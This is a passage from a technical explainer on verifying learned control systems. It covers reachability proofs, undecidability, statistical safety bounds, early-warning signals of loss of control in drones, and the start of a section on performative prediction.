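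The same method can prove safety under narrower conditions. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases on a finer grid in 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. The proof covers the system with rounding, not the original networks. It also checks the distance between aircraft only once per second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can get more than 2,000 feet closer in that time. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks.

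### What a finite-time proof contributes

A reachability proof covers every motion from the stated starting states during the stated time. Like a Lyapunov certificate, it can also include bounded disturbances and a parameter that varies within a given range. It then rules out tipping under those conditions during that time.

The time limit matters most near a bifurcation, where instability develops slowly. At a = 2.51, zero is unstable in the tanh loop with k = 1.5, but deviations grow by only about 1% per step. A state that starts at 0.01 takes about 210 steps to reach 0.1 and diverges soon afterward. A proof that it stays below 0.1 for 200 steps would be correct but would not show that it later diverges.

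A proof that covers a short time can sometimes be extended to all later times. At a = 2.0, the zonotope calculation showed that every state within ±0.5 moves to within ±0.33 in one step. Because the new range lies inside the old one, the same argument applies at every later step, and the state never leaves ±0.5. For larger systems, wrapping and other enclosure errors can make the computed range too wide to fit inside the old one, even when the true range does fit.

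A single proof does not locate the point outside its limits where behavior changes, but repeating the analysis for different conditions can narrow it down. In the contest's vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft initially descending at 19.5 feet per second stays clear of the other aircraft, and one descending at 25.5 does not. At 22.5, the outcome depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran found a near collision at an aircraft speed of 964 feet per second with the original networks, and proved that none occurs from 1,000 upward with the rounded version. This suggests that the danger ends between these speeds, but the proof does not cover the original networks.

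## Why do these proofs fail on large systems, and what replaces them?

The largest systems with proofs in the last two sections have 12 state variables. A delivery robot that steers by camera has thousands of inputs and a network with perhaps millions of weights, and it has to avoid pedestrians. Proofs for such a robot fail for four reasons: some of the questions are computationally hard, the work can grow steeply with the number of state variables, no equation gives the camera's image for a given scene, and often nobody has a trustworthy model of the robot and its surroundings. Faster computers help with the first two problems, but they can't supply a missing model.

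### Hard questions and undecidable ones

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The check is hard because ReLU units can encode a logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns and many conditions that must all hold, such as "x or y or not z". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the expression 1 − ReLU(z − x − y) is 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it does not. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. Checking whether some input meets all these requirements is then the same as solving the puzzle, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

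NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical cases can be far easier. The simple car from the ARCH-COMP contest has a controller with 500 ReLU units that acts 50 times, so the units have 2^25,000 conceivable on-off patterns over a run. In tests by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Closing the Loop*, 2026), the program CORA still verified the car in 13 seconds.

Without a time limit, a question can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every system in the class. In 2001, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved this for the global stability of saturated linear systems,

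x → σ(A·x),

where A is a matrix and σ clips every component to the range from −1 to 1. These systems are simple recurrent networks, since ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 does the same clipping. The difficulty is not peculiar to neural networks, though. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends the result to model predictive control, in which a conventional controller solves a small optimization problem at every step.

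Such proofs work by making the control loop simulate a computer. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs is enough to do this, even if the plant is trivial. A machine with two counters can run any program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero, and three numbers can store both counters and the current line of the program. If the loop reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops, a method that could always predict whether the loop reaches that state could also predict whether any program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

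Undecidability rules out a universal method, but a proof may still exist for a particular controller, such as the one line of algebra that gave the basin of the tanh loop. A program can also be right whenever it answers, provided it may sometimes give up, as the verifiers in the last two sections do. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) finds that stability problems are generally decidable if one bounds them and tolerates a small numerical error, and generally undecidable without the bounds. The constructions used to prove undecidability also store unlimited information in a few numbers, which takes unlimited precision or unlimited range, while real sensors have limited precision and range.

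Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, used AI models to prove that no algorithm can decide for all polynomial differential equations whether motions that start near an equilibrium stay near it. Arnold had posed this question in a 1976 collection of open problems. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) notes that Korda's proof for a special class of these equations needs very many variables. In practice, verifiers fail on much smaller systems, for more ordinary reasons than undecidability.

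### A hundred times the work for each variable

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability shows most clearly how cost can grow with dimension. For every state x, it computes a value V(x), the smallest margin to danger that the worst disturbance can cause within the time covered. Let l(x) be the margin at x itself and f(x, d) the next state under disturbance d. Starting from V₀ = l, each further time step gives

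Vₙ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), min over d of Vₙ(f(x, d)) ).

In the tanh loop with a = 2.0, k = 1.5, pushes of up to 0.1 and danger above 1.5, the state 1.3 has a margin of 0.20. Its value is 0.09 looking one step ahead and −0.08 looking two steps ahead. The negative value means that some sequence of pushes can take the loop into danger within two steps.

A computer stores V on a grid. With 100 points per axis, four variables need 10⁸ points, or 0.4 gigabytes. Twelve variables need 10²⁴ points, or about four trillion terabytes. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables.

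Within that limit, the method gives tight results. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied it to a simulated rover that drives past obstacles in the dark. The rover's possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 meters for every second since it last used its headlights. The grid had 100 points in each of its four dimensions (two position coordinates, heading and time). Bounding the neural controller's output on this grid took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and computing V took another 20 seconds. In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV, a program that propagates sets, marked a potentially unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one this method marked.

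Lin and colleagues also tried random testing on the conventional controller the network had learned to imitate. They simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random position errors. The results settled within the first 1,000 runs, but the tests still missed many unsafe states that the grid calculation found. Random errors partly cancel, but a collision may require errors that all push the same way.

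Programs that propagate sets do not need a grid, so adding variables does not necessarily make them fail. *Closing the Loop* introduces one called CLIPPER, which applies bound propagation and branch-and-bound to the plant and the controller together, over all time steps. It can split a state variable's range at any time step, not only at the start, which made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

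Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, after converting the motion into discrete steps. It proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the four problems where the property fails. On one version of the cart with a rotating weight, it took 0.7 seconds, while an earlier solver based on mixed-integer programming took 562 seconds. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other programs could handle the 12-variable quadrotor or the four-variable spacecraft docking task. But CLIPPER computed reachable sets for a 12-variable airplane in 15 seconds, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty.

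### Replacing the camera

Even a small camera image depends on the light, the weather and every object in view, and no equation gives the image for each state of the system. Researchers therefore train a generative model to produce these images, substitute it for the camera and verify the resulting control loop. The proof applies only to the loop with the generative model, so it does not cover the real camera.

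The most complete example is emergency braking, where a car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets how hard to brake 20 times per second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides the starting states, with distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure first simulates runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it tries to prove safety with forward and backward reachable sets, building on the methods behind CLIPPER.

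The procedure used two kinds of image generator as stand-ins. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces varied images from random numbers. The world model is much smaller and takes only the car's state and the height of the sun as inputs. The table lists cell counts and includes an earlier attempt by Cai, Fan and Bak.

| Stand-in | Study | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
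|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not yet analyzed. Most of the collisions would happen with any controller. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 meters per second each second, so it needs about 57 meters to stop from top speed. From about 32% of the starting states, no controller could stop in time.

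The complete proof for the grayscale GAN relies on inaccurate images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they score 0.449 against frames from a driving simulator, while the color world model's images score 0.823. There is no formal guarantee that either generator's images match those from a real camera, and the world model has no input for rain or fog. For the color version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates distance with a simpler type. In 10 GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original type and size, which was more than twice as accurate. A designer may therefore have to trade some accuracy for a network that is easier to verify.

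Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove all variation, so each state has exactly one image. They argue that random inputs without physical meaning only make the sets wider. On four simulated tasks lasting 20 steps, the bounds on how well a run meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting, which is why Akinwande and colleagues keep the sun as an input.

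Images still cause most of the looseness in Geng and colleagues' sets, on average 67% to 78% depending on the task, and the machine's equations cause the rest. When four starting variables could vary, 8% of the starting set for a cart-pole and 56% of the starting set for a braking car remained undecided after 800 seconds.

A learned generator is unnecessary if the scene is simple enough. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides an image into objects, such as a cart and its pole, and calculates how each one moves as the state changes. This gives rigorous bounds on every pixel, but only for simulated scenes that can be divided this way. Bounding a single 100-by-100-pixel image of the cart-pole takes 17 seconds.

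Another approach is to bound the error in what the controller infers from the image. Lin and colleagues did this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway. They verified that the aircraft stays on the runway if the errors in its estimated position and heading remain within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors on test images. With limits that cover 99.7%, the aircraft leaves the runway in the worst case. Other controller settings were still safe at 99.7%, so the calculation can guide design. But such a narrow margin offers little protection if fog makes large errors more common.

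### Machines and surroundings without a reliable model

All these methods also need equations for the machine. Treating errors in the equations as disturbances helps only if the errors have a known bound. If the equations are slightly wrong about when a robot's foot lands, the error in the contact force can briefly be as large as the force itself. With a disturbance that large, a useful proof over many steps is unlikely.

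People's movements at least have physical limits that a proof can use. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a pedestrian who may walk toward the car at 2 meters per second. Stopping from top speed takes 3.8 seconds, so the car needs about 7.6 meters of extra distance. Over a minute, though, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 120 meters, and if the proof allows for all these positions, the car may have no safe action. Assuming more reasonable behavior makes a proof possible, but the proof then depends on that assumption, as with Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruding aircraft flies straight. Other software may have no such physical limits, since an update can change its behavior overnight.

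Even when a machine is well understood, verification results can depend on how it is modeled. Four properties fail in the CLIPPER study, but programs in ARCH-COMP have proved three of them for continuous-time versions of the same tasks. The difference apparently comes from the conversion to discrete steps.

### Learning the value function

One substitute for a proof keeps the value function V but replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from the state and the time. In Feng and colleagues' version, V describes the best possible controller, so the network also provides a controller, which picks the action that raises V fastest. Training penalizes violations of the equation that V must satisfy. It also penalizes differences between the network's estimates and approximate values of V, which come from simulating many random action sequences and keeping the best.

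Training took about 3 hours for a quadrotor with 13 variables and about as long for an artificial system with 40. The 40-variable system is easier than it sounds because 39 of its variables do not influence one another, so it splits into two-variable problems. A race car with seven variables took 5 hours. Feng and colleagues conclude that training time depends more on the complexity of the problem than on the number of variables, although four examples are few for such a general claim.

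A learned V can be badly wrong. An earlier training method labeled far too many states as safe for a drone that moves only up and down. V therefore needs a separate check, and for large systems that check has to be statistical.

### What can test runs without a failure prove?

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

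The rule of three gives only a loose bound when a test is small. Feng and colleagues used their learned V to override a race car's ordinary controller when the car neared danger. The car never crashed in 30 simulated runs with the override, whereas it crashed every time without it. This is convincing evidence that the override helps, but by the rule of three the crash rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs without a crash.

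The same reasoning can correct a learned value function. The correction starts by simulating N random states and finding the highest learned value among the unsafe ones. Only states with values above this threshold are then accepted as safe. If the threshold is so low that more than a fraction ε of all states are unsafe but accepted, all N samples must have missed those states, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.1%, about 3,000 samples give 95% confidence. Reducing the chance of error to 10⁻¹⁶ takes only about 37,000 samples, because the number needed grows logarithmically as that chance shrinks.

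This is a simple form of conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranking of fresh samples. Feng and colleagues used a version that allows at most 0.1% of the accepted states to be unsafe, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of error. It accepted 93.7% of the quadrotor's state space and 76.1% of the race car's. For the drone, it accepted 24.6%, close to the 26.2% that is actually safe. The check correctly rejected the bad value function produced by the earlier training method, accepting none of its states.

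Scenario optimization applies similar reasoning to a design that has to work in all of N random cases. If the design problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, about

(2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

cases are enough to keep the failure rate below ε, except with probability β. Here d is the number of adjustable quantities. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻⁶, one quantity needs about 30,000 cases and 1,000 quantities need 2 million. Training a neural network is not convex, so the formula does not cover its weights. It is much easier to train the network first and then calibrate a single threshold on new samples.

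Sampling can also measure the size of a basin of attraction, by starting the loop from many random states and counting how many return to the attractor. If half of 10,000 runs return, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, whether the system has two variables or 200. However, sampling gives only the basin's size, and it can miss a thin strip of bad starting states, like the one in front of the road obstacle that Zou and colleagues studied.

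### Why the bound lapses when conditions change

All these bounds assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. Take the tanh loop with k = 1.5 and draw starting states evenly from −1 to 1. At a = 2.0, all 10,000 test runs succeed, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 0.03%. That bound is correct, but it applies only to a = 2.0. The true failure rate stays at zero until a reaches 2.14, where the edge of the basin enters the tested range, and then rises to 11% at a = 2.2, 53% at a = 2.4 and 100% at a = 2.5.

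Testing a wider range of starting states at several values of a would have shown the basin shrinking. With starts between −2 and 2, 64% of the runs recover at a = 2.0, 44% at a = 2.2 and 23% at a = 2.4. This test requires knowing which parameter to vary and having a simulator that can vary it.

A shift in the starting states has a similar effect. If the new distribution makes no state more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise at most c-fold, but c grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the tests of a 13-variable system use the full range of every variable, and in operation the machine uses only half of each range. Then c is 2¹³, or 8,192, and a tested failure rate of 0.1% guarantees nothing because the bound exceeds 100%.

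Tests could also draw the parameter at random, but the bound then applies to the average failure rate over all its values. A controller can satisfy an average bound of 0.03% and still fail every time the machine drifts into a particular 0.02% of the parameter range.

Feng and colleagues' drone illustrates this limit. They treated its maximum thrust as an extra state variable, ranging from 0 to 12 meters per second squared. The drone cannot hover below 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. The accepted region varies with maximum thrust, covering 56.5% of heights and speeds when maximum thrust is 12 and 24.6% on average. But the 99.9% guarantee applies to all accepted combinations of height, speed and thrust together, so the remaining unsafe ones could all lie near a single thrust value.

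## Can measurements give warning before the change?

Test results stop being valid when conditions drift, but the drift may show up in ordinary operating data as critical slowing down. Near many bifurcations, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it gets closer to the change. An operator can measure this slowing without equations for the machine or access to the controller's weights.

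### Slower recovery and larger swings

Near an equilibrium, a noisy closed loop with one state variable follows

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the deviation from the equilibrium, φ is the multiplier, and e is a new random push at each step, with standard deviation σ. The push is independent of x, so the variance after a step is φ² times the variance before it, plus σ². Once the variance V stops changing, V = φ²V + σ², which gives

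V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

Multiplying the first equation by x(t) and averaging gives φ·V, because the pushes average out. Dividing by V shows that the correlation between successive values is φ, so we can estimate the multiplier from a recording of normal operation.

The variance rises from 1.33σ² at φ = 0.5 to 5.3σ² at 0.9 and 50σ² at 0.99. At the same values of φ, a deviation takes 1, 7 and 69 steps to halve. The table shows the results of the formulas for the tanh loop with k = 1.5 and random pushes of size 0.1.

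| a | Correlation between successive values | Typical swing | Edge of the basin | Edge divided by swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 11 |
| 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 6.4 |
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 4.1 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 2.0 |

Treating the motion as diffusion in a potential well gives an average escape time of roughly a thousand steps at a = 2.3 and fewer than a hundred at a = 2.4. If a rises by 0.1 every 5,000 steps, the loop will almost certainly escape before a reaches 2.4. The correlation will still be below 0.9 at that point, so an alarm set to go off at 0.95 would give no warning.

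Measuring the correlation also takes time. An estimate from n steps has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). With 100 steps, the errors at φ = 0.8 and φ = 0.9 are 0.06 and 0.04, too large to tell the two values apart reliably. A thousand steps would be enough, but the loop rarely lasts that long at a = 2.4. So the alarm has to respond to a smaller rise, which makes false alarms more likely.

The correlation does not always rise toward 1. If the gain k increases instead of a, the multiplier and the correlation both fall toward −1, although the variance still grows. Near a Hopf bifurcation, the correlation depends on how far the oscillation advances per step. It levels off at 0.71 if the oscillation advances by 45° and stays near zero if it advances by 90°. Detecting a Hopf bifurcation requires estimating several multipliers together from several variables, which takes more data.

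The correlation between successive samples also depends on the sampling rate. If it is 0.9, recording the same loop ten times as often raises it to about 0.99. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the recovery rate α = −ln(φ)/δ, where φ is the correlation and δ is the time between samples.

### Which signal to record

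In a system with many variables, usually only one combination of them slows down. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that close to such a bifurcation, the covariance of variables i and j is approximately

s²·vᵢ·vⱼ/(2α),

where α is the slowest recovery rate, v describes the slow combination, and s measures how strongly the noise excites it. A variable with vᵢ = 0 gives no warning, and if s is zero, no variable does. For example, if x shrinks by half per step and y by 1%, with equal noise in both, the variance of y is 38 times that of x. Someone who records only x will see nothing unusual.

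In a system with many interacting parts, one can also measure the spread across the parts at a single moment. The parts may differ for reasons unrelated to tipping, so *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) subtracts each part's normal value before measuring the spread. The simulations covered four kinds of systems under ten conditions on 40 networks. In eight of the ten conditions, the corrected spread accelerated before tipping on at least 85% of the networks. Without the correction, the spread could shrink as tipping approached. Every simulation ended in tipping, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

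A controller can hide the slowing down by compensating for it, which complicates the choice of signal. Suppose an adaptive controller raises k along with a, so that the tanh loop's multiplier stays at 0.5. As a rises from 2 to 5, the state's variance and correlation do not change, but the half-width of the basin falls from 1.29 to 0.62. The controller's actions become three times as large, so recording them as well as the state would reveal that something has changed.

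### Scoring a warning

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, point out that nobody can check a prediction of tipping "at some unspecified time". A warning is testable if it gives a time limit, called the horizon, for tipping to occur. The hit rate is the share of tipping events for which the alarm sounds. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without tipping in which the alarm sounds.

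Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the method's skill. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that tips gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen case that does not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

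When tipping is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose one flight in 1,000 fails, and the detector catches every failure but also goes off on 18% of the flights that don't fail. Only about one alarm in 180 is then real. Landing after every alarm makes sense only if preventing one crash is worth about 180 unnecessary landings.

### Drones with damaged propellers

The best evidence from real machines comes from small four-rotor drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew one drone 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% of a propeller's blades cut off. They recorded the rotor speeds, which respond directly to the controller's actions. The drone consistently lost control near 30% damage and occasionally at 15% in demanding maneuvers, but at 10% it still followed its path almost normally.

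The correlation in the rotor speeds rose with damage. The probability that a damaged drone had a higher correlation than an undamaged one was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. Chance would give 0.5, so the signal at 10% damage is real but weak. The measurements also showed differences between the rotors, one of which had a motor running 5°C warmer than the others. They do not measure how much more damage the drone can take, and they must be compared with a reference from an undamaged drone.

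In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the method where they could control the approach to instability. In one simulation, a conventional controller balanced a pole on a cart while they increased the torque that topples the pole. Between half and twice the normal torque, the average error in the pole's angle hardly changed, but the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The correlation reached 0.83 at 2.5 times the normal torque, and at three times, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

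These correlations stayed well below 1, partly because the method subtracts a moving average from the signal to remove slow, normal corrections. The suggested length of that average is at most F/(4f) samples, where F is the sampling rate and f is the lowest frequency of interest. The correlation is then calculated over a window at least eight times as long. With the same settings, the normal cart's correlation was 0.74 when it started 10 centimeters off target and 0.71 when it started on target. This difference is more than half the rise in correlation from normal torque to twice that torque, so a reference value has to come from the same kind of operation.

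On a real drone, the method missed a thrust loss of about 14.5% in one rotor during hovering, because the correlation was the same as for a healthy drone. The correlation was higher when the drone flew figure eights, which it could still do with that loss. At a 21.5% loss, hovering gave a clear warning. In five figure-eight flights at that level, the drone crashed three times and climbed out of control twice.

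Predicting how much time is left before the change is harder. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*. They used three detectors that look for high correlations in time windows of different lengths, such as the last 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As instability builds up, high correlations fill the shortest window first, so its detector responds first. The authors use the delay before the second detector responds to help estimate when the third will respond, which they treat as a proxy for loss of control.

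Researchers made drones spin rapidly until motor delays caused them to tumble. On one drone, the method caught all 34 losses of control before the tilt reached 90°, but it also gave false alarms on 2 of 11 normal flights. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9%. The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, which is enough time for an automatic response but not for most human ones.

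On a smaller drone, the method had at least 83% fewer early false alarms than recurrent neural networks trained on the same drone's crashes, though its forecasts came later. It worked almost as well without crash data, when its developers assumed that correlations would lie between 0.9 and 1 at failure. With that assumption, it also caught all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones. The developers used normal flights from each new drone and changed the averaging windows for one of them, although they describe the method as working without retuning.

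### Forecasting the critical value

Predicting where or when a bifurcation will occur requires extrapolation. If a parameter drifts steadily toward a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero at the fold. Ashwin and colleagues fit a line to recent values of this square and raise an alarm if the line is below a threshold at the end of the horizon.

The tests of the method used simulated systems, with 100 runs that tipped within the horizon and 100 that did not for each combination of prediction time and horizon. The method predicted tipping well shortly before it happened and over short horizons, but its skill fell quickly for earlier predictions and longer horizons, even in the ideal case of a parameter moving steadily in one direction. Skill was lower still when the parameter could turn back, because a line fitted as the parameter approaches the critical value continues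 past that value even if the parameter turns back.

Extrapolating the multiplier can also predict the change too late. In the tanh loop with a constant push of 0.01, the fold is at a ≈ 2.43. Between a = 2.0 and 2.3, however, the multiplier rises almost exactly as it does without the push, and a straight line fitted over that range reaches 1 near a = 2.5. The multiplier starts the faster rise that reveals the fold only at about a = 2.4, where noise may already have caused an escape.

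Tipping can become impossible to predict when one system drives another. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system whose state sets the parameter of another system that runs 20 times as fast. In one version, this parameter changed only while the slow system was tipping. The fast system went through an ordinary fold, but warnings for it were no better than guesses because there was no earlier trend to extrapolate. A motor controller could face the same problem if its battery ages for months and then loses voltage within seconds.

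Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, separates detection from location. The method records the variance V at successive values of a parameter u and fits

V = A·(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B,

where u_c is the estimated critical value. In theory, γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for a Hopf or pitchfork bifurcation. If this curve fits clearly better than a straight line three times in a row, the method raises an alarm. The table shows results from 100 simulated runs per row, with at most 50 parameter values and 100 measurements at each. An estimate counts as close if its error is at most 10% of the distance from the starting value to the true critical value.

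| Simulated system | Detected | True critical value | Estimate (mean ± standard deviation) | Close estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states, independent noise | 100% | 3.079 | 3.010 ± 0.299 | 70% |
| Same, correlated noise, uneven spacing | 99% | 3.079 | 3.687 ± 3.859 | 32% |
| Over-harvested resource (fold) | 99% | 2.604 | 2.548 ± 0.085 | 91% |
| Consumer and resource (Hopf) | 100% | 2.6 | 2.379 ± 0.118 | 21% |

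Masuda's method gave no false alarms in 200 runs of two models without a bifurcation. In one of them, the variance grew in a straight line. Kendall's τ, a common measure of trend that equals 1 if a quantity rises at every step, averaged 0.87 for this model, higher than for any of the models with a bifurcation. A steady rise in variance is therefore weak evidence of an approaching bifurcation. However, the test favored Masuda's method, because a straight line is the alternative it is designed to rule out. Vibration that grows at an increasing rate as a bearing wears out might still cause a false alarm.

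### Forecasters that learn from examples

Researchers can train a neural network to recognize an approaching bifurcation from simulated recordings, instead of choosing a statistic by hand. The network can use features that variance and correlation leave out. Du Plessis and colleagues report that such classifiers can give more correct warnings and fewer false alarms than slowing-down statistics, but remain prone to false alarms on data unlike their training set.

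Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a classifier to recognize flickering, in which noise moves a system back and forth between two attractors before it settles in the new one. The training set contained 4,000 simulated recordings, half of them with flickering. They tested the classifier on six models not used in training, with comparison runs in which only the noise temporarily increased. In most cases, variance separated flickering from increased noise about as well as chance (area under the curve of about 0.5), while the classifier did much better on all six models.

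The classifier detected flickering in three of five real recordings, two of them body temperatures of hibernating dormice and one a sediment record of an ancient climate. It missed the other two, also from dormice, perhaps because the spacing of their temperature spikes was unlike anything in the training data. Flickering also requires a second attractor from which the system can return. The tanh loop has none within its model, so it fails the first time it escapes.

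A different kind of forecaster learns how the system moves and takes the parameter as an extra input. One version is a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections and trained output weights. The user trains it on recordings at several safe parameter values, then runs it at values the real system has not reached. In 2021, Kong, Fan, Grebogi and Lai used this method to predict the collapse of simulated chaotic systems, including a food chain. A chaotic system visits many different states, so it provides more varied training data than a well-regulated machine does.

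Griss Salas and King restrict the learned model so that it can represent several equilibria and hysteresis. They write the rate of change of the state as

f(x)·(x − g(x, u)),

where u is the control input, f and g are neural networks, and f is always negative. The equilibria are the states where x = g(x, u). With one state variable, an equilibrium is stable if the slope of g with respect to x is below 1, so a fold occurs where that slope reaches 1. The method is meant for systems that settle at an equilibrium under constant inputs. It is therefore unsuitable for predicting an oscillation like the one that destroyed the X-15-3.

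### Changes that come without warning

Slowing down gives warning only if the system approaches the change gradually. If damage moves the tanh loop from a = 2.0 to a = 2.6 in one step, the correlation stays at 0.5 until the damage occurs, so the recording gives no warning. Van Beers and colleagues exclude collisions and sudden catastrophic faults from their forecasts for this reason.

When the plant's balance point moves, whether measurements give warning depends on how its speed changes. The tanh loop's limit is about 0.21 per step at a = 2.0. If the speed rises gradually toward that limit, the multiplier increases from 0.5 at rest to 0.56 at a speed of 0.1 and 0.87 at 0.2, which leaves time to detect the change. If the speed jumps from 0 to 0.25, it exceeds the limit immediately and leaves no time. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest measuring the distance to the moving boundary between recovery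 and tipping instead, but this requires a model and a forecast of future conditions.

A single large shock can also push a system out of its basin, even if the system recovers quickly from small ones. The variance may even fall as this risk grows. In the tanh loop with k = 1.5, it falls by 9% as a rises from 1.2 to 1.5, although the basin shrinks. An operator who relies on the variance would conclude that the loop has become safer.

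ReLU controllers can also change abruptly through border collisions, in which the multiplier may skip the critical value. In the map with slopes of 0.5 and −3.5, the correlation stays close to 0.5 until noise starts to carry the state across the boundary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, crossings become common only when the equilibrium is within about 0.02 of the boundary. The first sign is then an occasional large swing in one direction rather than slower recovery. Ashwin and colleagues expect extrapolation to be unreliable in nonsmooth systems.

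It is unclear how serious this is for a large ReLU network. If thousands of units each change the slope only slightly, the multiplier moves toward its critical value in many small steps, and the usual statistics may still give warning. An operator who can read the network's internal values could also monitor how close each unit is to switching. This would show that a boundary is near, but not whether crossing it is dangerous.

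### Little evidence on learned controllers

Published tests of early-warning statistics on learned controllers or deployed AI systems seem to be very rare. The drones and the simulated cart all had conventional controllers, and the drone experiments used neural networks only as competing forecasters. The results are still relevant to learned controllers because slowing down is a property of the closed loop, however the controller was made. But they do not show how often learned controllers fail through a gradual loss of stability that these statistics can detect.

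The formulas may fit learned walking controllers particularly poorly, because they assume small random deviations around a stable equilibrium, and many of these controllers produce chaotic motion. The gait itself then makes consecutive measurements correlated, so a change in the correlation could simply come from a change in walking speed. A useful first test would be to gradually increase the load on a trained walker in simulation until it falls, and compare its recordings with those from equally long runs in which the load stays at a safe level.

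## What happens when a deployed model is retrained on data it has influenced?

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a navigation service forecasts an empty road, drivers take that road and fill it. In both cases, the next training set contains effects of the current model. The model and the people it makes predictions about form a closed loop, much like the loop in an adaptive controller that updates its own gains, except that each retraining is one step.

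*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions performative if they influence what they predict. Let θ be the parameters of the deployed model and D(θ) the distribution of the data that appear while it is in use. The retraining map G takes θ to the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ). An equilibrium of this map is a performatively stable model, because retraining it on D(θ) returns the same model.

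### A loop with one number

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes visitors will watch a video. Without the model, the average would be μ. The platform shows a video more prominently when the prediction θ is high, so the average becomes μ + εθ. Squared error is lowest at the average, so retraining gives

θ ← μ + εθ.

The multiplier is ε, and the equilibrium is μ/(1 − ε). The table starts from θ = 0 with μ = 1.

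| ε | Equilibrium | Rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 1.998 | 2.00 |
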